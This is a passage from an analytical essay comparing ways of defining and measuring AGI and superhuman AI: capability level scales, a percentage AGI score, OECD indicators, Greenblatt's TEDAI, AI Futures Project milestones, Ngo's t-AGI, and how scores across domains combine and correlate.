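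- G.2: it masters a group of closely related tasks. They place Waymo's self-driving cars here.
- G.3: it works in several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. They place ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
- G.4: it works in the majority of human cognitive domains.
- G.5: it can do all human cognitive tasks.

The objection applies more to the two columns than to the definition behind them, because Morris and colleagues define generality as a range of tasks, which can be any size. Still, the finer scale helps at the lower end, where it separates a Go program from a self-driving car, which has to steer, plan a route and obey traffic rules.

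The generality scale helps less at the upper end. G.4 requires a majority of domains, so a rater needs a list of domains, just as a rater using the DeepMind scale needs a list of tasks. G.3 is also very wide. It includes both ChatGPT-3.5, which could only chat, and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated the Claude system higher on autonomy and on the complexity of its goals.

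The five degrees also barely measure how well a system performs. Reporting the share of tasks on which a system reaches each threshold could combine breadth and depth. For example, a system might match the median skilled adult on 80% of tasks, reach the 90th percentile on 40%, and beat everyone on 10%. This is more informative than a single level, but it requires human results on every task.

### A score from 0 to 100%

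*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) replaces the levels with a percentage. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence. Psychologists built this theory from more than a century of statistical work on which mental abilities tend to go together in people, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

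Hendrycks and colleagues take ten domains from this theory, weight each at 10%, and divide each further. General knowledge, for example, has five parts worth 2% each: common sense, science, social science, history and culture. They describe the tasks rather than provide a fixed set of questions that a computer can mark, and people check by hand whether a system can do them, using the best tests available at the time. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100%, which counts as AGI.

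GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. The table shows how many of the ten points each model earned in each domain. The last column gives different weights, which Reynolds (2025) offers as an illustration in *From Checklists to Clusters*.

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Reynolds's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 13% |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 12% |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 13% |
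| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 14% |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 12% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 8% |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 8% |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 6% |

Both models scored zero for retaining new information, such as a user's preferences or the gist of a story they had read earlier. A person with this profile could do calculus but could not remember yesterday's meeting.

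It is less clear what 100% means in human terms. The sample questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, but also the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the role of Iran's Guardian Council, and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many well-educated adults would miss at least one of these. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want abilities that educated individuals frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. But a system needs every item for a full score, so the standard may be higher than almost any adult could meet. Testing a sample of educated adults on the same tasks would settle this. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, cites the AGI score among existing efforts and criticizes them for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

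### Whether the ten scores can be averaged

Reynolds objects to the equal weights. A system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage earns nine points, the same as a system with 90% on knowledge and nothing on speed. He thinks the first system is much worse, because a slow system can still learn over time, while one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. He proposes weighting each domain by how closely it is tied to general intelligence in people and by how much other abilities depend on it.

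Reynolds's illustrative weights don't follow this argument, because they lower memory storage from 10% to 7%. A system that remembers nothing new loses less under these weights than under equal ones. Applying them to the published results raises GPT-5's score from 57% to about 64% and GPT-4's from 27% to about 30%. Reynolds says that the weights are only a starting point and that developers should publish both scores.

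Reynolds also objects to testing a system only once. He imagines a model that scores 70% on reasoning and then 30% on similar problems a day later. This seems unlikely if nobody altered the model in between. His objection is stronger for memory, because a model can seem to remember a user's preferences while they are still in the text it is processing, then lose them when the session ends. Reynolds suggests teaching a system something and testing it in later sessions, without the earlier text.

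Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the averaging itself, because an ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He uses a family of averages, Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p), where each s is a domain score and the exponent p controls how much compensation to allow. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more heavily. For two domains with scores of 100 and 25, the three averages are 62.5, 50 and 40. Fourati then takes the mean of the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. (He starts from 58% for GPT-5, a point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give.)

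Fourati is right that the ordinary average hides GPT-5's zero for memory storage, but his alternative, the geometric mean, handles zeros awkwardly. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, however good the other nine scores are. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with 0.000001, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage, which is still almost complete failure, its geometric mean would have been about 39%. Much of the result therefore depends on a number Fourati chose for numerical convenience.

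As support, he points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles, and that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of the way to AGI are different quantities, and there is no particular reason for them to match.

Changing the weights or the average doesn't help if the units are different. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) makes this point about any score that combines several domains. Putting law and mathematics on the same scale from zero to one doesn't show that an increase of 0.05 is the same amount of improvement in both. In legal work, a high mathematics score doesn't make up for citing a case that nobody can find. A combined score may still predict something specific well. However, Hendrycks and colleagues say that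 theirs doesn't directly predict automation or economic effects, so it is hard to know what to expect from a rise from 57% to 60%.

### OpenAI's five levels

The public knows OpenAI's internal scale only at second hand. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the company had five levels for tracking its progress toward human-level AI:

1. AI that can hold a conversation
2. "Reasoners" that solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools
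3. Agents that act on a user's behalf
4. AI that can come up with innovations
5. AI that can do the work of an organisation

According to the report, OpenAI considered itself to be at level 1 and approaching level 2.

Only level 2 names a kind of person. Levels 3 and 4 describe activities, and level 5 refers to an organisation. Critics object that this is no longer a scale of human-level AI. A system with doctorate-level ability in every subject, working at machine speed, already exceeds any individual. A system that does the work of an entire organisation resembles a kind of superintelligence Bostrom describes, in which many smaller intelligences together outperform any person.

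They also doubt that the levels form a sequence. Many people work independently for days but can't solve problems like someone with a doctorate, and people without doctorates run grocery stores, taxi companies and factories. So an AI might be able to run a company before it can invent anything. If systems can reach the levels in any order, a system at level 4 may not have reached level 3.

OpenAI's products have followed the list so far, with a reasoning model in late 2024 and more capable agents after that. But a company that plans its work around a list will tend to release things in that order, so this is weak evidence that the order is necessary. More recent results fit the critics' view better. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture looks like level 4, but OpenAI's agents still often need human help with tasks lasting a few hours, which suggests that level 3 is incomplete.

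### The OECD's separate scales

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rates each domain separately. Its AI Capability Indicators are nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers abilities that AI has had for a long time, and an AI at level 5 can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. A group of experts rated the most advanced systems of November 2024. They put four domains at level 3: language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They put the other five at level 2: social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence.

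A system must consistently and reliably show most aspects of a level to qualify for it. The experts judged language models to be on the border between levels 2 and 3 for language, and chose level 3. The models had most of the abilities described at level 3, but they reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn as they went along.

These levels don't measure how a system ranks against people. On the problem-solving scale, programs that plan logistics better than any human are only at level 2, because they do so only in a narrow area. On the DeepMind scale, the same programs would be "Superhuman Narrow AI".

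The nine ratings also describe the field as a whole, and no single AI system available in 2024 had all of them. Creativity is rated at level 3 because of AlphaZero, which found surprising strategies in board games, while language models are typically at level 2 on that scale.

A level 3 on one scale is not equivalent to a level 3 on another. For example, AI stops making up facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale but already evaluates knowledge critically at level 3 of the metacognition scale, even though these abilities are closely related. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to harmonise the scales. It also explains that all the ratings are 2 or 3 partly because it built the scales with past achievements at the bottom and unsolved problems at the top. An average of the nine ratings would therefore mean very little, and the OECD doesn't calculate one.

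### Who has placed a real system

Raters have used most of these scales on real systems, but usually by judgement and without testing people on the same tasks.

| Scale | What a rater needs | Systems placed so far |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | A list of tasks, a number for "most", and results from skilled adults | Examples up to 2023, by the authors' own estimate |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A list of domains and a standard for mastery | Four systems, by the authors' own judgement |
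| Hendrycks and colleagues | People to check each task by hand | GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| OpenAI | Published criteria for each level | OpenAI's technology in 2024, by its own account |
| OECD | Experts who can weigh the evidence in each domain | The best systems of November 2024 |
| Burnell and colleagues | New private tests and a large human sample | None |

The AGI score is the easiest to apply, since anyone can work through the tasks, but its published results are out of date. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. New results would be most interesting for memory storage, where one improvement could add as many as ten points.

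The DeepMind ratings are older still. Todd notes that even the 2025 update has AI at "Emerging AGI" and not yet at "Competent AGI". Todd reports the rating correctly, but Morris and colleagues kept their original assessment from September 2023 and its examples, such as Bard and Llama 2. The update is therefore not evidence that they tested the models of 2025 and found them below level 2.

Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, have since proposed a way to get the missing human results. They divide cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. The AI and a large sample of people would take the same private tests of each faculty, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would show what percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty. The three profiles they publish are all of hypothetical systems,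 because good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

Their reference group, unlike the earlier paper's, is meant to be a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, whether or not they have any particular skill. This makes the group much easier to recruit, but it lowers the bar for specialised work, since an AI that knows more law than 99% of such adults may still know less than the median lawyer.

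A sample also can't establish that a system is better than everyone. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best score depends heavily on who takes part, and a sample probably won't include the best living mathematician. To show that a system has reached level 5 of the DeepMind scale, testers would have to find the top experts in each field.

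## What would an AI have to do to outperform the top human experts?

A definition can refer to the top experts before anyone has found a way to test an AI against them. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed such a definition in 2024 in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He used "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TEDAI (other authors write TED-AI), to name the point at which human cognitive labour becomes totally obsolete. People sometimes define AGI this way, but he thought a separate, more precise term would be clearer.

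A TEDAI must "strictly dominate" top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks that people can do by remote work. It must also be at least twice as fast as they are and cost no more than five times as much. The experts may use AI, but only systems available by January 2023.

### What each condition rules out

Greenblatt explains the cost limit and the January 2023 limit in footnotes. He doesn't explain the other conditions, but the reasons for them aren't hard to work out.

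Strict dominance is a combination rule under which an AI can't make up for poor editing with brilliant mathematics, as it could under the averages in the previous section. A TEDAI has to beat, not just match, the best editors at editing and the best mathematicians at mathematics. The reference group therefore changes with the task, and an AI gets no credit for knowing more law than a biologist.

The words "virtually all" keep one odd task from delaying the label for years. Greenblatt gives no percentage, so people could still disagree about whether 95% of tasks is enough. The definition covers only remote work, so a shortage of good robots can't delay TEDAI. This excludes nursing and plumbing but includes negotiation, teaching and management, which people can do over a video call.

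Greenblatt measures speed by how long the AI takes to finish the task. An AI that writes a thousand words a second but needs forty attempts may be slower than an expert who gets it right the first time. Without a speed condition, an AI could qualify by producing better plans than the experts, even if the plans came too late to be useful. Employers would then still want people for urgent work.

The cost limit rules out an AI that outperforms experts only by using enormous amounts of computing on each problem. Suppose the best available expert takes ten hours to write a contract and charges $2,000. A TEDAI must produce a better contract within five hours, for at most $10,000.

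Greenblatt compares AI with experts who can use only the AI tools available in January 2023. They could use the first version of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, but not GPT-4, released in March 2023. This limit prevents an AI from being compared with itself. If the best tax lawyers in 2030 answered every question by asking an AI and passing on its reply, that AI could never outperform them. Greenblatt also wanted to keep the standard from rising as AI greatly increases people's abilities.

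This limit gets harder to apply every year, because testers would need top experts willing to work without the tools they normally use. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had a related problem when it measured how much AI speeds up programmers. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), METR thought its estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. A test of TEDAI could lose some of the best experts for the same reason.

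### Prices and the weakest task

Greenblatt's first version required a TEDAI to cost at most half as much as the experts. He dropped this requirement because the price of labour depends on what AI can do. Suppose an AI does for $40 what an expert does for $100. Employers switch to the AI, which raises the price of computing and lowers experts' pay, until the AI costs $55 and the expert $60. The AI no longer meets the requirement, even though it is as capable as before.

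The factor of five helps, because prices that move towards each other stay well within it, but an AI could still lose the label because of a task where it is weak. If it costs four times as much as an expert on that task, it would lose the label if computing doubled in price and the expert's fee stayed the same. Greenblatt suggests holding wages and computing prices at the levels they would have reached if AI had not automated any labour. This would make the standard stable, but somebody would have to estimate those prices, and the estimate would get less reliable the longer AI had been changing the economy.

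Critics have pointed out that the cost condition doesn't fit the stated aim. If an expert can do a task for a fifth of the AI's price, human labour at that task isn't obsolete, because an employer who doesn't need the best work will hire the human. The older condition has a different weakness. Companies spend far less on computing than on cognitive labour. If that ratio were one to twenty, and every dollar of computing replaced two dollars of labour, all the computing in the economy would replace only a tenth of the labour. An AI could therefore do every task at half the human price and still leave most of the income from cognitive work with humans.

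The same critics think TEDAI would still be extremely powerful, because a system that beats the top experts even at its weakest tasks will probably be far ahead of them at most others. Grace made the same argument about "human-level" AI, but it is stronger for TEDAI because the standard is much higher.

Greenblatt guesses that a TEDAI would feel roughly as smart as a top expert and would dominate through its other advantages. The critics expect it to feel much smarter than a top expert in more than half of all domains, with surprising weaknesses in a few. They add that developers will find it easier to make an AI seem smart than to make it do a good job. The critics' view seems more likely if AI abilities remain uneven. It could be wrong if companies work hardest on their systems' worst weaknesses, since the last of these might then disappear before the systems far surpassed top experts in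 their strongest domains.

### Experience that belongs to one job

Another objection is that some experts have knowledge that no AI has had the chance to acquire. The supply chain for AI chips probably includes an engineer who has spent years managing one operation and knows all its quirks. An AI might be able to take over her job after a month of learning and some help from her, but not on its first day. Because there are many such jobs, and developers would have put in the work only for the important tasks, TEDAI might arrive long after AI had overtaken people at all of those tasks.

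One way to address this is to count a task if AI could take it over after some preparation. The researcher Tom Davidson uses a rule of this kind in a model of how fast AI might advance, calling a task "readily" automatable if organisations could make the necessary changes profitably, and within a year if they treated it as a priority. The critics who raised the objection think a year is too long when the milestones may be only months apart. They are also unsure about requiring a profit, because a company may sensibly leave a person in a job that AI could do if AI labour has even more valuable uses elsewhere.

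Greenblatt has since accepted that his definition doesn't settle this. He now uses TED-AI to mean an AI that an employer would strictly prefer to hire over any human expert, setting aside experience that is very specific to the job. He wants this to hold in important domains such as mechanical engineering and drone research.

The revised reading is closer to how employers treat people. A company that hires an excellent engineer doesn't expect her to know its factory already. But much of a top expert's ability comes from experience, and it isn't clear how much of that experience counts as narrow. An engineer learns from experience how one particular machine fails, which is specific to her job, but she also learns how machines of that type fail, which is probably expertise.

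It also matters whether the AI can acquire the experience. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories on the AGI test of Hendrycks and colleagues. If an AI like that lacked an engineer's knowledge of her factory, it would still lack it a year later, so setting the gap aside would treat a permanent weakness as temporary. Requiring the AI to learn the job within a fixed period avoids this mistake.

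Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, treats gaps of this sort as nearly all that remains. According to *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026), he wrote in November 2026 that "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", rather than intelligence, now stop models from greatly surpassing people in every field. Greenblatt's revised reading would set aside only some of these obstacles. Choosing experiments and learning from them is a large part of what top scientists do, so an AI that was bad at it would not dominate them.

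Wang's main example is also narrower than his conclusion. A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with help from the company's model Claude. Other mathematicians were still checking the proof. If correct, it would be an extraordinary result in mathematics, but it wouldn't show how quickly an AI could learn to run a chip factory.

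### The AI Futures Project's five milestones

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group has largely replaced the term "AGI" with more specific milestones, including TED-AI. The table gives the conditions from its *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which each system is hypothetically dropped into the present day. "Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

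| Milestone | What the AI must be able to do | Computing it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (AC) | Match the output of an AI project's whole coding staff working without AI | 5% of the project's supply |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | Qualify as an AC, and match the research taste of a staff who were all as good as the project's top researcher | 1% for research, 5% for coding |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Qualify as an AC, and lead the top researcher by twice that researcher's lead over the median one | Same as SAR |
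| TED-AI | Fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the US, after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources | Half of US computing for AI, for any 10% of those jobs |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Do those jobs so well that it leads the best human by twice that person's lead over the median professional | Not stated |

The first three milestones cover only AI research, so an AI could reach them and still be poor at law or teaching. Greenblatt wishes he had included SAR in his own list. He thinks it probably comes before TEDAI, which requires an AI to overcome every weakness relative to humans, including in vision.

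In 2026 the AI Futures Project began to describe the earlier milestones as choices a company might face. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts AC at the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This choice is easier to picture than a comparison of output, but it leaves out the option of using both engineers and AI. Using both might give the best results, so a company could pass this point and still hire engineers.

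A company's preference can also change even if its AI hasn't improved. If AI has written most of a program, engineers who have never read the code closely will struggle to maintain it alone, so giving up AI becomes harder each year. The 2025 wording avoids this problem because its test is whether AI could match a team of human coders today.

In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defined SAR as the point at which a company that had to choose between AI researchers alone and the world's best human researchers without AI would choose the AI. The 2025 version used the top researcher at the project as the standard, who may not be among the best in the world. In *AI 2027*, the standard was a team of the project's best researchers, with thirty times as many of them, each working thirty times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, so predictions about "SAR"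 from early 2025 and late 2026 concern very different systems.

Unlike Greenblatt's, the Project's TED-AI has no separate condition for speed, and it replaces the limit on price with a limit on the share of the country's computing, which doesn't change when wages fall. The three months of preparation give the AI time to learn particular jobs. The Project's short definition also requires only that the AI be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, while Greenblatt requires it to be better. However, Lifland and colleagues wrote "better than" in November.

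The short definition and the detailed test don't quite match, because an AI might pass the test and still do worse than the best people at the hardest work. Automating a job may require only that the AI do it as well as the people who usually hold it. An AI could replace every remote bookkeeper without being better than the best of them. The 5% of jobs that the test leaves out could also include many that top experts hold, such as research posts in mathematics.

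For SIAR, the Project has to say what it means to be twice as far ahead. It imagines drawing an endless supply of researchers from whatever process produced the project's real staff, for example by sampling from parallel Earths. If the AI would beat a fraction p of them, its score is s = Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ converts the fraction into a number of standard deviations above the median on a bell curve. The AI is a SIAR when

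s(AI) − s(top) = 2 × (s(top) − s(median)).

The median researcher scores zero, so the AI must score three times as high as the top researcher. If the top researcher is one in a thousand, with a score of about 3.1, the AI needs about 9.3. On a bell curve, roughly one person in 10²⁰ scores that high, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. The formula makes "twice as far" exact, but nobody can check whether an AI has reached that score, because people that rare can't be observed. The formula also breaks down if the AI is better than any human the process could produce, because p is then 1 and the score is infinite.

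The ASI definition also changes who counts as the median professional. In a small elite profession, the median member may be nearly as good as the best, so an AI could double that gap with only a slight lead over the best. The Project therefore takes the median of an imaginary profession made up of everyone who took the SAT, the American university entrance exam, as if they had all been professionally trained in the task. This makes the standard more consistent across occupations, but it again compares the AI with people nobody can test.

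Other writers don't always keep the Project's distinctions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a November 2026 commentary on the Project's forecasts, treats both SAR and TED-AI as forms of superintelligence, but the Project uses that term for a later milestone. Someone reading a forecast of "superintelligence" needs to know whether the forecaster means an AI that can take over AI research or one that far exceeds the best humans at almost everything.

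### Experts with a time limit

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed another way to make the comparison with experts precise. He calls an AI a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to be good at recognising objects in pictures, for example, while a one-hour AGI would have to write short articles and a one-month AGI would have to supervise large projects. This definition gives AGI a series of thresholds instead of one. Greenblatt's rough guess is that a TEDAI corresponds to a t of more than a year.

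The time limit covers the task but not the years of study before it. The physicist Edward Witten could probably answer some questions about string theory in a second, but only because he has spent decades on the subject. An AI might need to be very capable to match those one-second answers. One proposed fix is to assume that the human starts out knowing only things that appear several times on the internet.

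Ngo leaves very specific knowledge out of the comparison, much as Greenblatt does. He expects a month of new research into lidar, which measures distances with lasers, to take a one-month AGI. But he thinks it is unfair to ask an AI the specific questions that one lidar expert has been studying, because the test then fits that person too closely. The chip engineer's experience raises much the same difficulty.

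Greenblatt objects to t-AGI because he isn't confident that task length is the key variable, so he doesn't want to build it into the way people discuss capability. He prefers to describe earlier levels by how much AI speeds up the labour of AI research. He also says he has no good sense of what different values of t feel like, which value current systems have reached, or how anyone could measure this even in principle.

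The second objection is somewhat weaker now that METR estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. But METR's tasks mostly involve software, and completing a task in half of attempts is different from beating most experts at it. Ngo's definition covers most cognitive tasks, and nobody has measured t across that range.

The forecasters' experience supports the first objection. Lifland and colleagues first used METR's results to predict when an automated coder would arrive, but found it unclear how long the tasks it could do would have to be, or whether any finite length would be enough. An AI that is better than people at tasks of up to a month may still be worse at a ten-year project. If it is better at tasks of every length, no value of t describes it. The forecasters now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

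Another objection is that t limits the humans' time but not the AI's resources. If an AI can match a month of expert work only by using a huge amount of computing, people may disagree about whether it is a one-month AGI. This may make little practical difference for now, because developers improve their systems so quickly that results that are absurdly expensive with one model often become affordable with the next. But the definition would still need a limit like Greenblatt's to settle a dispute about a particular system.

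### From one expert to many

Ngo extends his scale to groups. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together on a task for time t, and he typically thinks of superintelligence as beating eight billion people working together for one year. Group size and time aren't interchangeable, even when the total working time is the same. A thousand people could read through a large archive in a day, but none of them could learn a new branch of mathematics in that time, as one person might in a thousand days.

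Some definitions of AGI implicitly compare AI with a group of people. An AI that can do everything humans can do, for example, has a breadth that no individual human has. Keep the Future Human, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, remarks that no human has the type of intelligence its standard for full AGI requires, and that only a large collection of top experts would have it, if they could be combined. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a related doubt by asking whether humans are truly general.

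Keep the Future Human illustrates this level of ability with an imagined person who combines the ten most knowledgeable and competent people the reader knows of, such as scientists, executives, engineers and writers. This person also speaks a hundred languages, has a prodigious memory, never gets tired and works for less than the minimum wage. Aguirre uses the separate terms "human-competitive" and "expert-competitive" for AI that performs a broad range of tasks at the level of a typical professional or a human expert, respectively. He reserves "superintelligence" for AI that can do things no collection of humans could do.

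A person with the combined skills of ten experts can notice that a problem in biology resembles one she knows from engineering, while a team of those ten experts has to discover the resemblance by talking. But a team can divide the work, and its members can catch each other's mistakes. An AI that beats the best individual at every task could therefore still lose to five hundred engineers designing a processor together, if only one copy of it is running.

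Greenblatt doesn't specify how many copies of the AI may work on a task. His limits on speed and cost are relative to the experts, and it isn't clear whether those experts may work in teams. The AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder is clearer, because the AI has to replace a project's whole coding staff and can run as many copies as 5% of the project's computing allows. Ngo's n also specifies the size of the human group, but his largest group is impossible to test. Eight billion people have never worked together on a single task for a year, so nobody knows what an AI would have to do to beat them.

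## What does a label mean when the people it names are good at different things?

Suppose a company announces that its new AI has reached the level of a famous polymath. She is best known as a mathematician, but she also writes software, knows some biology, argues well in print and has run large research projects. The table compares her with the AI, using made-up scores. Each score is a percentile among people who do that kind of work professionally, so 80 means better than 80% of them.

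| Domain | AI | Polymath |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Programming | 99 | 90 |
| Biology | 92 | 50 |
| Persuasive writing | 80 | 70 |
| Managing a long project | 40 | 85 |
| Average | 82.2 | 79.0 |

Whether the company is right depends on the combination rule. If she is considered only as a mathematician, the company is right, because the two scores in mathematics are equal. It is also right under "better in most", since the AI scores higher in programming, biology and persuasive writing, and under "better on average", by 82.2 to 79.0. But the AI fails under "at least as good in all", because it manages projects worse than the median professional. It also fails against the best professional in each domain, even in mathematics, because in a profession of 100,000 mathematicians, about a hundred are better than someone at the 99.9th percentile.

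Two people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whether the AI has reached her level.

The AI's win on average also depends on how the domains are weighted and divided. Each domain counts for a fifth of the total. If managing a project counted for slightly more than a quarter, and the other four domains shared the rest equally, the polymath would win. She would also win, by about 80 to 75, if the company split that domain into planning and staff supervision and both kept the original scores.

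Percentiles are odd to average because equal steps in percentile are not equal steps in skill. On a bell curve, moving from the 99th percentile to the 99.9th is about three times as large a gain in skill as moving from the 50th to the 60th, even though it means overtaking less than 1% of the profession instead of 10%. If we convert the scores to standard deviations before averaging, the AI still has the higher average, and managing a project would need a weight of about 35% to change that.

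The best rule depends on what the listener wants to know. A university that needs theorems proved can ignore four of the five rows. An employer who wants to replace the polymath entirely needs an AI that is good enough in all five, or must also hire a manager. A government worried about biological weapons mainly needs the biology score, which an average would hide.

### How severe "every" is

Succeeding in every domain gets much harder as the number of domains grows. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of reaching the standard in each domain, and passing in one doesn't affect its chance of passing in another. Its chance of passing in all of n domains is 0.99ⁿ, which is 0.37 for 100 domains and 0.007 for 500. To have even a 50% chance of passing in all 500, it would need about a 99.86% chance in each.

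Allowing a few failures changes the result a lot. The same AI has a more than 99.9% chance of passing in at least 95 of the 100 domains. This is a good reason to write "virtually all" in a definition, as Greenblatt does for TEDAI.

Errors in testing have the same effect. If an AI is good enough at every task but has a 1% chance of failing each test through bad luck, it has a 63% chance of failing at least one of 100 tests.

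Real domains aren't independent, however. If success in every domain depended on one underlying ability, an AI that passed in one would probably pass in the rest, and its chance of passing in all 500 could be close to 99%. So how hard it is to pass in "every" domain depends on how strongly abilities in different domains are correlated.

### A named person, any one person, and the best person for each task

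People often run together three different references:

- **A named person.** The AI has to match Einstein, say, or the polymath. A speaker who uses a name usually has only one of that person's abilities in mind.
- **Any one person across many domains.** The AI has to do better over the whole range than any individual does over the same range. The individual can't call in a specialist for the parts she is bad at.
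- **The best person in each domain.** The AI has to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best manager at management. TEDAI uses this reference.

Beating every person's average across domains can be much easier than beating the best person in each domain. In a world with only two people, Anna might score 100 in mathematics and 20 in biology, while Ben scores 20 in mathematics and 100 in biology. An AI that scores 80 in both has a higher average than either of them, since they each average 60, but Anna is still better at mathematics and Ben is still better at biology.

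The phrase "better than any human" fits both standards. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine is ambiguous in the same way, because "any man however clever" could mean each man taken as a whole, or whichever man is best at each activity. Some forecasters explicitly choose the easier standard. For example, they might predict that AI will write better business plans than any individual could, averaged across all the clients of a large consulting firm, even if a shipping expert could still write a better plan for a shipping company.

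The two standards would be equally hard if the same person were best at everything, but that rarely happens, even with closely related abilities. *Why the tails come apart* (2015) gives the example of tennis, where champions have fast serves but a few other good players serve faster. Similarly, the richest people tend to be smart, but they are not the smartest. If Bill Gates is about four standard deviations above average in intelligence, he is only one of the smartest tens of thousands of people. A list of the best person in each of a hundred domains would therefore probably include many different people.

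### Why one name works fairly well for people

We still learn something about a stranger when a friend calls her "an Einstein", because people who are good at one kind of mental test tend to be good at others. People with better verbal skills, for example, tend to have better spatial skills and memories. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) put the average correlation between people's scores on different ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. (A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means neither helps predict the other.) Psychologists summarize this pattern with a single number called g, for general intelligence, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in test scores.

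A correlation of 0.5 between abilities makes one name useful but not very precise. If abilities follow a bell curve, a person at the 99.9th percentile in one ability is 3.09 standard deviations above the mean. People at that level are, on average, half as far above the mean in another ability, at about the 94th percentile. Only about 4% of them also reach the top 0.1% there. So a brilliant mathematician probably writes well but is unlikely to be one of the best writers in the country.

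These figures describe test scores, but most professional skills also take years of training. A physicist with a high g could probably have become a good surgeon, but she would still need surgical training before she could operate. When people call an AI "Einstein-level", they are usually interested in what it can already do, and g is weaker evidence of that.

Psychologists also disagree about what g is. It may be a real capacity that causes people to do well on many tests. But the correlations between tests could also arise if each test draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. On that view, g summarizes a person's scores without explaining them.

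### Whether AI abilities go together

Among AI models, too, those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ilić and Gignac collected the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variation. They point out that general intelligence in people means this pattern of correlations and is present at every level of ability. If "artificial general intelligence" meant the same thing, quite weak models could have it. Most people who use the term mean a level of ability, so finding a general factor in AI models' scores doesn't show that the models are near human level.

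In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied how the pattern changed over time, using scores on 14 benchmarks from 39 models released from February 2019 to December 2025. Most of the possible scores were missing because developers rarely test new models on old benchmarks, and the old models were never tested on the new ones. Only 19 models had results on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

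Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation among models. This sum, the first component, which he calls G, captured 90% of the variation in the five benchmarks. He gives a figure of 40 to 60% for people.

That comparison makes AI look more unified than it is, because newer models are better than older ones at almost everything. A psychologist who gave the same tests to children aged four to eighteen would also find very high correlations, mostly because older children do better on all of them. Krakauer therefore estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and measured how far each model was above or below that trend. The first component still captured 77% of the variance. This is evidence of a real common factor, though his sample is small.

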